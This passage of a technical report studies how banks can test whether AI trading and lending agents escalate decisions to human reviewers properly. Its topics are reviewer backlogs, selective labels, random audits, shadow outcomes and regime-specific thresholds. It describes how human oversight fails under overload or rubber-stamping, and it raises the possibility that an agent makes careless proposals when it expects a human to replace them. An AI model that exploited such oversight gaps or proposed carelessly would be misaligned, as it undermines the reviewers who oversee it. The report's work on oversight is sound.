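| Its confidence falls, but reviewers are overloaded | 40% | 85% | 75% | 79% |

In the first row, the agent failed to detect the change. In the last row, it escalated sensibly, but reliability is still 11 points lower than in the calm market. The bank needs to report all these figures for each regime, because the final reliability does not show whether the agent or the review process needs fixing.

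READY's test also puts the burden of proof on the agent, whereas Kupiec's test rejects a model only on strong evidence against it. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of its solo decisions stay within the limit, the hedging agent would need 299 solo decisions without an exception. After 100 crisis decisions without an exception, the lower bound on that share is only 97%, yet the agent would pass Kupiec's test on the same record. READY's standard is more suitable for a bank deciding whether to let an agent act alone in a crisis, but a single crisis will rarely include enough decisions to meet it.

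The experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju is easier to repeat for a crisis, because a bank can measure an implicit threshold from the model's choices without data on rare losses. The bank could show its agent 250 calm and 250 turbulent cases with the same stated accuracy. If the true escalation rate is near 50%, the standard error from 250 independent cases is about three percentage points. If the agent's threshold differs between the two sets, the bank knows that the market description affects the agent's choices even when the stated accuracy is the same.

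The bank could then remove the signal to see whether the agent's self-estimate falls in turbulent cases as much as its accuracy does. A third version would give the agent an accuracy figure from the calm period and a description of a turbulent market. An agent that escalates more often in this version is allowing for the possibility that the figure is out of date. The accuracy figures for the first two versions should use only data from before each case, so that the agent doesn't get better information than it could have had at the time.

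### When escalations exceed the reviewers' capacity

Both experiments treat human review as available whenever the agent asks for it. Suppose a bank's staff can review 30 cases a day, the agent normally escalates 20, and a crisis raises this to 90. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors are costly, gives a formula for the backlog. Applied to the number of cases, it is

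tomorrow's backlog = max(0, today's backlog + new cases − daily capacity).

The backlog therefore grows by 60 cases a day. After five days, 300 cases are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten trading days for a reviewer. When escalations fall back to 20 a day, the staff can clear only ten old cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 30 trading days.

The bank could not detect the overload on crisis days from the average review rate alone. If one day in ten is a crisis day, the agent escalates an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 cases a day, which is below the capacity of 30.

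Delays become serious even before escalations exceed capacity. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, applies a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = chance that a new case has to wait / (daily capacity − daily escalations).

Suppose three reviewers can each handle ten cases in an eight-hour day, and arrivals and review times vary randomly as the formula assumes. The average wait is about 21 minutes with 20 escalations a day, but it rises to over two hours with 27 and seven and a half hours with 29. In a real crisis, many cases would arrive at once, so waits would probably be longer.

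Besanson compares the wait for human approval with the time someone has to undo the action cheaply. If the wait is longer, escalation comes too late to be useful. Besanson proposes refusing any action that no human approves in time. That is sensible for the paper's example of a large purchase order, but refusing a hedge leaves the trading desk exposed. A bank would need to choose a safer default in advance, such as a smaller standard hedge.

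### When reviewers hurry

Reviewers could avoid a backlog by working faster. Three reviewers working eight-hour days can spend 48 minutes on each case if there are 30 cases a day, but only 16 minutes if there are 90. The records would then show no backlog, even though the quality of the reviews may have fallen. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that use AI. In its model, errors missed in review can return as extra work for the same team, so hurried reviews may save less time than they seem to.

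This makes READY's assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time important. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's rule would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's rule would qualify only if they were right at least 80.5% of the time. Lowering the assumption to 80% for all systems and targets, and choosing new thresholds, raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%.

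Human review can be much less than 90% effective. According to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests and that human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People approving prompts in their own work are not comparable to trained risk staff, but the figures are a reason to measure reviewers' reliability instead of assuming it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed for oversight. If that is true on a trading desk, reviewers may be least practised when a crisis follows a long calm.

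Reviewers' errors also change which decisions the agent should escalate. If reviewers are right with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the agent should escalate only if

p < q − c_l/c_w.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one at the end of its work. If a wrong action costs 100 times as much as a review and reviewers are right 99.5% of the time, the threshold is 98.5%. If overload reduces reviewers' accuracy to 95%, the threshold falls to 94%. If the crisis also makes a wrong action four times as costly, the threshold rises only to 94.75%. An agent whose true chance of being right is 96% should then act alone, although it should have escalated if reviewers were perfect. The bank therefore needs to know how loaded the review queue was at that moment to decide whether an escalation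 was missed or needless.

### What a test must record about the queue

A record of only the agent's choices could make the crisis week look excellent even if staff left most cases unreviewed. If the agent correctly escalated all 90 cases a day, it would have no exceptions, no missed escalations and no needless ones. Over five days, staff working at their normal pace would have reviewed only 150 of its 450 cases.

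*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and tracking queue age, time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A bank testing escalation would need these records and a few others.

| Record | What the bank can check |
|---|---|
| Time of each escalation and the deadline for acting | Whether a review could still have helped |
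| Cases waiting and reviewers on duty at that time | Whether the queue could absorb another case |
| The agent's proposed action and stated risk | Whether reviewers took the riskiest cases first |
| When the reviewer opened the case, and the minutes spent on it | Whether reviews became later or more hurried |
| The reviewer's decision | Whether reviewers approved more proposals unchanged as the queue grew |
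| What happened if nobody reviewed the case in time | Whether the default action caused a loss |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers caught, by workload | How far overload reduced their accuracy |

The bank should separately count escalations that expire without a review. If the default action then breaches the loss limit, the combined system has failed even though the agent escalated.

The stated risks matter because review order can change the result. Suppose 30 of the 90 daily cases each have a 10% chance of breaching the limit and the other 60 each have a 2% chance. If the system carries out the agent's proposal whenever a case expires, and reviewers prevent every breach in the cases they reach, reviewing the 30 riskiest cases leaves 1.2 expected breaches a day, compared with 2.8 if they review 30 at random. Putting the riskiest cases first works only if the agent can still tell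 its risky decisions from its safe ones in a crisis.

*Flow-by-Flow* suggests setting the workload limit below the point at which error rates start to rise, then checking that quality does not slip later by using planted errors, which are cases whose correct answer the bank already knows. A bank can find that point on a calm day by giving its staff a mock queue of 90 old cases, some with planted errors, and comparing how many they catch with the result on a 30-case day.

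## Loans and money-laundering alerts: judging escalations when the right answer is missing

An escalation backtest often lacks the clear daily answer available in a VaR backtest, where the loss either exceeded the forecast or did not. If a trader rejects the agent's hedge, nobody sees what the hedge would have earned, and the trader may have been wrong to reject it. Some answers come late, as when a borrower defaults in the third year of a loan. Even a prompt and accurate outcome may not show whether a decision was sound, because a sound decision can lose money by chance.

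Lenders and money-laundering investigators faced missing answers long before banks had AI agents, and some of their methods work for escalations too.

### Why losses are a poor guide to missed escalations

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions in a year, escalates 800 and carries out the other 9,200 alone. It should have escalated 140 of those 9,200, because each had an 8% chance of breaching the loss limit. It was right to handle the other 9,060, which each had a 0.2% chance.

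The 9,060 sound decisions would produce about 18 breaches, and the 140 missed escalations about 11. A bank that treated every breach as a missed escalation would blame the agent for about 18 sound decisions and overlook about 129 of the 140 real mistakes, because those didn't lead to a breach.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on assessing language models' decisions, argues that outcomes measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, since they depend partly on events outside the decision maker's control. It also notes that compiling a list of correct choices to use instead is often impractical.

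Outcomes are still useful across many decisions, where a bank can compare the number of breaches with the sum of the agent's stated risks. They are less useful in a crisis, because if the market rebounds the day after a panic, all the reckless bets on a recovery pay off at once.

### Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant

A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is the recorded outcome, and the labels are selective because an earlier decision determined which of them exist. Judges create the same gap when they detain a defendant before trial, because nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

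Lenders reject the applicants who look riskiest, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample. A model may do well on approved applicants and badly on rejected ones. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

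*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the online lender LendingClub. Only 53,367, about 14%, became loans with a known outcome. Mansouri compared three models that predict default, scoring each by its average error on the worst 5% of cases. On the granted loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest error (0.661). In estimates for all applicants, that model had the highest error of the three (0.813), and a different model had the lowest (0.733). These estimates involve a good deal of extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 received a loan.

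An agent's escalations create the same kind of gap, because the bank sees the results of the agent's proposals only when the agent acted alone. Past human decisions don't fill this gap, because the lender may have been wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used such decisions as the correct answers for their loan cases.

A bank also has to wait years to learn whether a granted loan will be repaid. If it checked its agent's loans after six months, it would count very few defaults, however bad the loans were. In a recession, lenders may let borrowers postpone payments, which delays the evidence further.

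### Using lenient decision-makers to test stricter ones

Decision-makers differ in leniency, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method called contraction. It starts with the cases that the most lenient person approved, because that group has the most known outcomes. The model then removes the riskiest cases until its approval rate matches that of a stricter person.

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of which 72 default, and the strict officer approves 700, of which 42 default. An agent then reviews the lenient officer's 900 loans and rejects the 200 it considers riskiest. If 28 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the agent did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The bank knows the outcomes of all 900 loans because the lenient officer approved them.

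The method works even if officers notice things the records leave out, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. By contrast, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers when decision-makers may have had unrecorded information, and needs extra assumptions to narrow that range to a single figure.

But contraction depends on assumptions of its own:

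- Chance must decide who gets which application. If the bank sends hard cases to its senior officer, the two groups are not comparable.
- The agent must agree with the lenient officer's 100 rejections. If it would have approved some of those applicants, their outcomes are missing.
- The lenient officer sets a ceiling. The data can't show how the agent would perform if it approved more than 90% of applicants.

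Kleinberg and colleagues studied the same problem with judges' bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Courts often assign cases to judges nearly at random, so the method suits bail decisions better than most lending.

A bank could create a similar comparison for escalation by running two copies of its agent with different thresholds, say 98% and 99%, and assigning small trades to them at random. The 98% copy would carry out some trades that the 99% copy would escalate, so the bank would see how those trades turned out. If very few of them breached the limit, the 99% copy would probably be escalating needlessly.

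This source of evidence can disappear in a crisis. If all loan officers tighten their standards together, no lenient officer is left to supply the outcomes. Similarly, if both copies of the agent escalate nearly everything, the bank learns almost nothing by comparing them.

### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

When no lenient decision-maker exists, a bank can still ask how different the missing outcomes could plausibly be. Mansouri does this with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The method assumes that, among cases that look the same on record, the odds for hidden outcomes are at most Γ times higher or lower than the odds for observed ones. If p is the observed probability, the hidden probability lies between

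p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Suppose 2% of an agent's solo decisions of a certain kind breached the limit, and the agent escalated 800 others that looked the same on record. With Γ = 3, between 0.7% and 5.8% of the escalated proposals would have breached it, or between 5 and 46 proposals. More data on solo decisions would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about decisions that nobody observed.

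The right value of Γ can't be determined from the data, and intervals calculated with too low a value can miss the true risk. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayment by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, all with a true Γ of 3. Intervals calculated with a Γ below 2 never contained the true risk. With Γ set to 3, they contained it in 11 to 14 of the 20 cases, and in 19 or 20 once Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling error.

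If an agent follows its threshold strictly, it may never act alone on decisions like those it escalates. The bank then has no observed rate to start from, just as LendingClub had no loans to applicants with scores below 660. In a crisis, the agent may also escalate because of something the records don't capture, so a value of Γ chosen in a calm year would probably be too low.

### Testing below the line

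Banks use software to monitor payments for signs of money laundering. The software lets most transactions pass and sends an alert to a human investigator when one looks suspicious, so it is already an escalation system. If the investigator agrees, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Investigators normally look only at transactions with an alert, so a bank can count its false alarms but not the suspicious transactions it missed.

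Banks test "below the line" to find some of the misses. In *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) describes raising and lowering alert thresholds in a test environment and measuring the output. For example, if a rule flags customers who deposit more than $20,000 in cash in a week, the bank could lower the threshold to $15,000 and investigate a sample of the extra alerts. The original threshold is too high if one in four of these turns out to be suspicious, but probably low enough if only one in 500 does. Raising the threshold to $25,000 would show which alerts the bank could do without. Testing below the line can therefore reveal missed escalations, while testing above it can reveal needless ones.

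U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle, and tested a few transactions outside the limits. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the bank regularly found in these tests that it should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%. It stopped the tests instead of hiring more investigators. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, cited both the alert limits and the end of the testing in its action against the bank.

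During the criminal investigation, U.S. Bank reviewed six months of transactions again without its old restrictions. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, a rate of about 9%. The lower rate may mean that transactions further below the line were less suspicious than those the bank had tested, though the periods and methods also differed. A rate from a narrow sample doesn't apply to everything below the line.

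Newer systems use machine learning to decide which alerts need an investigator. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes a bank whose model gives every alert a risk score. Investigators review the high-risk alerts. The system closes the low-risk ones automatically, and staff check a sample of them. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the system wrongly closed, which is close to a missed-escalation rate.

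The European Union is moving in a similar direction. In June 2026 its anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), published draft guidelines on monitoring. According to the law firm CMS in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), firms may close cases automatically only when automated analysis finds no sign of suspicion, and they must test their monitoring regularly. The testing matters because a system that misses a warning sign will also have no grounds to keep the case open.

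For a trading agent, the region just below the line consists of solo decisions with a stated risk slightly under 1%. Checking only those would catch mild overconfidence but miss a trade with a stated risk of 0.1% and a true risk of 8%, the sort of error to expect when the agent relies on data from calm markets during a panic. HKMA reports that some banks review their thresholds every 12 to 24 months and also after a trigger such as a surge in alerts or a new kind of crime. For an agent, the trigger could be a jump in volatility.

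### A random audit of solo decisions

In a random audit, human reviewers examine a randomly chosen share of the decisions the agent carried out alone, including those it considered perfectly safe. Let mᵢ be 1 if solo decision i was a missed escalation and 0 if it was not. The bank wants the total, M = Σ mᵢ. It chooses in advance a probability aᵢ of auditing each decision, and estimates

M = Σ mᵢ / aᵢ, adding up only the audited decisions.

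Each missed escalation that reviewers find therefore counts 1/aᵢ times. The estimate is right on average because decision i enters the sum with probability aᵢ, so its average contribution is aᵢ × mᵢ/aᵢ = mᵢ. This holds for any audit probabilities, as long as none is zero.

If the bank audits 5% of the 9,200 solo decisions, reviewers look at 460. If they judge seven of those to be missed escalations, the estimate for all 9,200 is 140 (7 × 20), or 1.5%.

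The estimate is rough because the audit found only seven missed escalations. The exact 95% interval for the rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 0.61% to 3.11%, or between 56 and 286 missed escalations in 9,200 decisions. At the lower rate, an audit of 460 decisions would have a 2.5% chance of finding seven or more, and at the upper rate it would have a 2.5% chance of finding seven or fewer. Even if the audit had found none, the bank could say with 95% confidence only that there were no more than about 60 among the 9,200 decisions.

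The estimate also shows what share of the decisions that needed a human reached one. If reviewers conclude that 600 of the agent's 800 escalations were proper, the agent escalated 600 of the about 740 decisions that needed a human, or 81%. Given the interval, the true share could be from 68% to 91%. A bank can't get this figure from the exception rate or the escalation rate.

### Auditing more heavily near the threshold

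A bank can get more from the same 460 reviews by concentrating them where missed escalations are most likely. Suppose 920 of the solo decisions had a stated risk just under the 1% limit. The bank audits one in five of these (184) and one in 30 of the other 8,280 (276). Each missed escalation found just under the limit then counts as five, and each one found elsewhere counts as 30.

| Audit of 460 decisions | Missed escalations found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
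|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 7 | 140 | 56 to 286 |
| Heavier near the threshold | 28 near it, none elsewhere | 140 | 93 to 257 |
| Heavier near the threshold | 22 near it, 1 elsewhere | 140 | 76 to 277 |

The intervals in the last two rows come from a method for weighted counts that tends to make them too wide. The interval in the second row is almost 30% narrower than in the first. A uniform audit would need around 900 reviews to get an interval that narrow. The weights are essential, because without them 28 findings in 460 reviews would give an estimated total of 560.

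The third row is a reason not to concentrate the audit too heavily near the threshold. One finding far from it accounts for 30 of the 140, and the interval is only slightly narrower than the uniform audit's. The gain from concentrating depends on whether the agent's mistakes lie near its threshold, and an agent that is confidently wrong will make them elsewhere.

*Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper on combining predictions with a limited number of checked cases, also notes that choosing informative cases gives more precise estimates than choosing uniformly at random. In Mansouri's loan experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the estimated ambiguity when the method chose the cases, but only 16% when they were chosen at random. The method favoured cases whose outcomes were uncertain and would greatly affect the size of the error. Those reductions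 are in the range of possible risks under an assumed Γ, so a bank shouldn't expect its audit interval to shrink by as much.

Decisions made during a crisis need a higher audit rate. If 500 of the 9,200 solo decisions came during a crisis, a 5% audit would cover only 25 of them. If it found three missed escalations, the estimated rate would be 12%, with an interval of 13 to 156 missed escalations among the 500. If the bank instead audited 250 and found 30, the interval would narrow to 41 to 84. The bank can draw this larger sample from the log after the crisis, though by then the reviewers will know what happened.

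### Who decides what the right answer was

So far the calculations have assumed that the reviewers are right. Because missed escalations are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the count. Suppose they recognise 90% of missed escalations and wrongly flag 1% of sound decisions. Of 460 audited decisions, about 450 are sound, so four or five of the seven findings may be false. If f is the rate of false flags and s the share of real ones that reviewers recognise, the corrected rate is

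(observed rate − f) / (s − f) = (1.52% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.59%.

The estimate falls from 140 missed escalations to 54. This correction requires f and s, which the bank can estimate by including test cases with known answers in the audit.

Having several people review each case separately helps more. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 1% of sound decisions and their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly flag about 0.03%. The bank should also report how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose three decisions are flagged by all three reviewers, seven by at least two, and 15 by at least one. The estimated total is then 60, 140 or 300, depending on which standard the bank uses.

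*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses agreement among experts where outcomes are missing. This is reasonable if experts agree because they recognise the same danger. But they may agree because they share a mistaken belief, such as the conviction before 2007 that mortgage securities were safe.

The trader's response to an escalated case also doesn't reliably show whether the agent was right to escalate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people who override an algorithm may be adding information it lacked or bringing back human mistakes. If a trader approves the agent's proposal unchanged, the escalation may have been needless, or the trader may have been in a hurry.

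Reviewers also need protection from hindsight, because people who know that a trade lost money tend to think the danger was obvious. The review file should contain only what was available when the agent decided: the prices and news it had received, the desk's positions, its proposal and the relative cost of errors at the time. It should leave out the result and whether the agent escalated. If the bank mixes escalated decisions with decisions the agent made alone in the same audit, reviewers can judge both without knowing which is which.

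Reviewers also need a question they can answer. Few people can tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk by reading a file, although the agent should handle the first decision and escalate the second. Written criteria are easier to apply, such as whether the data were out of date, whether volatility had doubled, or whether the agent had never traded the instrument before. As with a reference rule, the bank should write these criteria before it sees the cases.

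All of this gets harder in a crisis. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions because nearly everything looks dangerous, a majority will wrongly flag 2.8%, even if their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes probably won't be independent, since all three are reading the same alarming news. Blinding can also fail, because anyone who sees the VIX above 80 in a file about the pandemic will know it dates from March 2020 and what the market did next. Reviewing a decision within hours, before its outcome is known, avoids hindsight, but in a crisis the reviewers are also needed for live escalations.

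### Shadow outcomes for escalated decisions

An audit of solo decisions leaves out the proposals the agent escalated, so the bank needs shadow outcomes for those. The agent has to record a complete proposal, including the instrument, size and time, before it hands over. The bank then prices the trade at the quotes available at that moment, using the lower price for a sale and the higher one for a purchase. It subtracts trading costs and values the position the next evening.

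One shadow outcome proves as little as one loss, so the bank has to judge shadow outcomes in groups. An agent may also propose something careless if it expects a human to replace the proposal. The bank can guard against this by asking for the proposal before the agent decides whether to escalate.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the prices used. Suppose the desk's limit is $200,000 and the agent's proposal would have lost an estimated $170,000. In a calm market, where the estimate might be wrong by $5,000, the bank can record that the proposal would have stayed within the limit. In a panic, with few quotes and wide gaps between buying and selling prices, the error might be $60,000. The loss would then be between $110,000 and $230,000, and the bank can't tell whether the proposal would have breached the limit. A large trade would also have moved the price, which repricing doesn't account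 for.

The bank should count such cases as undetermined instead of classing them as breaches or non-breaches. If 100 crisis escalations include four clear breaches and 20 undetermined cases, the breach rate is between 4% and 24%. An agent that estimated an average risk of 10% might have been too cautious or not nearly cautious enough.

A bank can't use market prices to tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. It has to rely on similar loans it granted, with limits like Mansouri's on how much the rejected loans could differ from them.

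The only way to see a real outcome is to let some of the proposals go ahead. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on recent statistical work, distinguishes between systems in live use, which a randomised trial can compare, and systems that have never been used, for which past data may only put bounds on performance. A bank could run a small trial by letting the agent carry out a random 5% of its escalated proposals for trades too small to do serious harm. With 800 such proposals a year, that would be 40 trades, each representing 20 proposals.

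If each of the 40 trades has a 5% chance of breaching the limit, and a breach costs as much as 100 reviews, the expected cost is 200 reviews. The bank saves 40 reviews by running the trial, so the net expected cost is 160. That may be acceptable in a normal year. In a crisis each trade is riskier, so the bank would have good reason to suspend the trial. It would then have no real outcomes for the proposals its agent escalated during the crisis.

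## Thresholds that change with the regime: SHIFT-JEV and adaptive conformal inference

An escalation threshold that works in a calm market may let too many bad decisions through in a panic. A bank could give its agent a separate threshold for each regime, or a single threshold that tightens after mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly outside trading. Separate thresholds only help if the bank can tell, on the day, which regime the market is in.

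### Identifying the regime

The simplest method is to sort days into volatility bands. A bank might call a day calm if the VIX closed below 20 the evening before, turbulent if it closed above 30, and intermediate otherwise. Anyone can check these labels, and they use no data from after the decision. But the boundaries are arbitrary, and the label would change every few days if the VIX hovered around 30. The bank can reduce this switching by, for example, ending a turbulent period only when the VIX closes below 25.

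Bands that use past price moves instead of option prices react more slowly. Suppose the typical daily move jumps from 0.5% to 3%, and the bank calls a market turbulent when volatility over the past 20 days exceeds 1.5%. The label would change only after five days of the larger moves.

The economist James Hamilton proposed a statistical alternative in 1989. It is a switching model of the kind that Ang and Timmermann reviewed, and it treats the regime as hidden and infers it from the data. Suppose that each day turbulence has a 95% chance of continuing and calm has a 1% chance of ending. If q is the probability that yesterday was turbulent, the probability that today will be is

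f = 0.95 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q).

After the market closes, the model multiplies the odds of turbulence, f/(1 − f), by how much more likely the day's return was under turbulence than under calm. If a typical move is 1% in the calm regime and 3% in the turbulent one, a 4% fall is about 400 times as likely under turbulence, so one such day usually brings the probability of turbulence close to 1. A 1% move is about half as likely under turbulence as under calm, so it lowers the probability.

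Change-point tests look for a change in the data without naming the new regime. A common one, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + z − k).

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest measurement lies above its normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. If k is 0.5 and the alarm level is 5, daily measurements two standard deviations above normal trigger the alarm on the fourth day, as the running total goes from 1.5 to 3, 4.5 and 6. A lower alarm level reacts sooner but causes more false alarms. These tests are useful when the new regime is unlike any in the past, because Hamilton's model can only assign a day to one of the regimes it already has.

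### Why labels made with later data flatter an agent

Hamilton's model can also use later data to revise its probabilities for earlier days. Statisticians call the revised probabilities "smoothed" and the original ones, which use data only up to the day in question, "filtered". The table applies the example above to four days, assuming a 1% probability of turbulence the evening before the first day and an average return of zero in both regimes.

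| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the market's move | 2.5% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Probability of turbulence that morning | 2% | 10% | 6% | 52% |
| Filtered probability, after the close | 10% | 5% | 54% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed probability, looking back after day 4 | 76% | 84% | 99% | 99.8% |

Suppose the agent must escalate whenever the probability of turbulence is above 50%. In a live market, it would act alone on the first three days and escalate on the fourth. If the backtest uses the smoothed probabilities, the agent escalates from the first day and avoids losses it would actually have taken. This is a form of look-ahead, in which the agent uses information from after the decision date.

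Smoothed labels can distort the result even if the agent never sees them. Suppose its decisions on days 1 and 3 breached the loss limit. Based on the probabilities available each morning, both exceptions count as calm-regime exceptions and show that the agent was slow to notice the regime change. Smoothed labels would count them as turbulent instead, leaving no exceptions in the calm regime. The price moves that caused the losses also produced the labels, so days labelled calm will contain few exceptions almost by definition.

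A regime-conditional test should therefore group decisions by the probability available when the agent made them. The filtered probability already includes that day's return, so the bank should use the previous evening's probability, carried forward one day. It should also estimate the model's volatilities and switching probabilities from earlier data only. If the bank fits the model to data that include March 2020 and then runs it day by day through that month, the turbulent regime will already reflect how violent the crash became.

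Labels made in hindsight are still useful for describing history, as when O'Brien and Szerszen split their bank data at June 2007, but they can't show how an agent would have performed live.

### How SHIFT-JEV sets its thresholds

*SHIFT-JEV*, a preprint from October 2026, gives each known regime its own threshold. It works with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a bank customer's message. When a model abstains, a company would usually pass the case to a person. The system has four parts:

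1. A formula estimates the risk that each answer is wrong. It uses the probability of the model's preferred option, its lead over the runner-up and the number of options. For the smaller of the two main models, it also uses whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order. The researchers fitted the formula to familiar data and to two "proxy" datasets that stood in for unfamiliar conditions.
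2. The researchers certify a threshold for each known regime. They split the labelled cases in half, use the first half to fit the formula and propose thresholds, and test the thresholds on the second half, from strictest to most lenient. A threshold passes if they can say with 90% confidence that the error rate among the answered cases is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure.
3. The system compares each new case with examples from the known regimes and uses the threshold of the closest one. If the case is too far from all of them, the system applies a cautious threshold, which is the stricter of those certified on the familiar and proxy data.
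4. CUSUM and two other tests monitor the stream of cases. After an alarm, the cautious threshold applies to every case.

For a trading agent, the familiar data could be calm days, and the proxy data could come from an earlier crisis such as 2008.

If new cases in a regime come from the same population as the cases used for certification, the error rate stays within the target with at least 90% probability. *SHIFT-JEV* acknowledges that no such guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen before, so the researchers could only count how often the error rate went over the target in those cases.

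### What happened when the data shifted

The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times each and tested each version under nine shifted conditions, for a total of 27 tests per model. The shifts included new subjects, changes in how often each answer was correct, and reworded or reordered options. The table gives the results for a target error rate of 10%.

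| Rule | Smaller model: tests over target | Smaller model: cases answered | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence, one threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned risk score, one threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Full system, a threshold for each regime | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| Stricter threshold for every case | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

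The learned score did better than plain confidence, especially for the smaller model. One likely reason is that the learned score takes the number of options into account. A confidence of 60% means something different when a model chooses between two options than when it chooses among 77.

Routing cases to separate thresholds changed little, because the cautious threshold was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every case produced the fewest overshoots. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirming on new data. The tests also reused the same cases across training runs, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would. Still, the result gives a bank reason to try a simple approach first, certifying one threshold on calm days and another on past crises, then using the stricter one all the time.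 This would cause more needless escalations in calm markets.

At a target of 5%, the full system abstained on every familiar case in five of six runs, mostly because it had too few cases to certify any threshold. It never exceeded the target on the shifted data, but the smaller model answered none of those cases and the larger one answered only 1.4%.

CUSUM alarms detected 97% to 100% of the fully shifted streams within 2 to 13 cases when the subject matter changed or when cases appeared that fitted none of the options. This held whether they used the risk score or the distance from familiar examples. But when the only change was how often each option was the correct answer, detectors based on confidence or on the appearance of the inputs caught no more than 1% of the streams, because each case still looked normal and the models were as confident as before.

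A test that compared the model's recent mix of answers with its usual mix caught 95% of those changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. A bank could do the same by checking whether an agent that normally proposes as many purchases as sales has started to propose mostly sales. The check needs only the agent's own decisions. In the experiment, the test took about 36 cases to raise an alarm, which would be over seven weeks for an agent that makes one decision per trading day. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams with no shift, although the researchers aimed for at most 5%.

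Raising the threshold after an alarm usually helped. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But on a set of customer requests, half of which fitted none of the options, that share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model. The model answered only 5% of cases under the stricter threshold, down from 14%, and those answers were no safer. Raising a threshold only helps if the risk score still separates good decisions from bad ones.

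### How much data each regime needs

As with READY's test, certification takes more data than a crisis is likely to provide. If an agent makes n independent decisions without an error, the bank can be 90% confident that the true error rate is at most a only if

(1 − a)^n ≤ 0.1.

The left-hand side is the probability of n successes in a row if the true error rate were a. The next table lists the smallest n that satisfies this condition, and the corresponding n if one error occurs.

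| Error rate to certify | Decisions needed with no errors | Decisions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |

In the 2020 crash, the S&P 500 took 23 trading days to fall from its peak on 19 February to its low on 23 March. If the hedging agent had acted alone on 22 of those days without a breach, the bank could have certified a 10% error rate just as the crash ended. To certify the 1% rate the agent is supposed to meet, the bank would need data from ten such crashes without a breach. It would also need separate data to propose the thresholds.

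A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true risk is 0.5% per decision, half the permitted rate, it has only a 32% chance of making 230 decisions without a breach. At a true risk of 0.2%, the chance is 63%.

A bank could get more decisions by combining several crises, but it would have to assume that the crises were alike. A threshold certified on data from 2008 might not suit a crisis in which government bonds stop protecting against falls in shares. Having the agent make more decisions each day adds less evidence than the number of decisions suggests, because decisions made on the same day tend to fail together. The bank could also define fewer regimes. With three regimes, it would need at least 690 decisions without a breach to certify the 1% rate in all of them.

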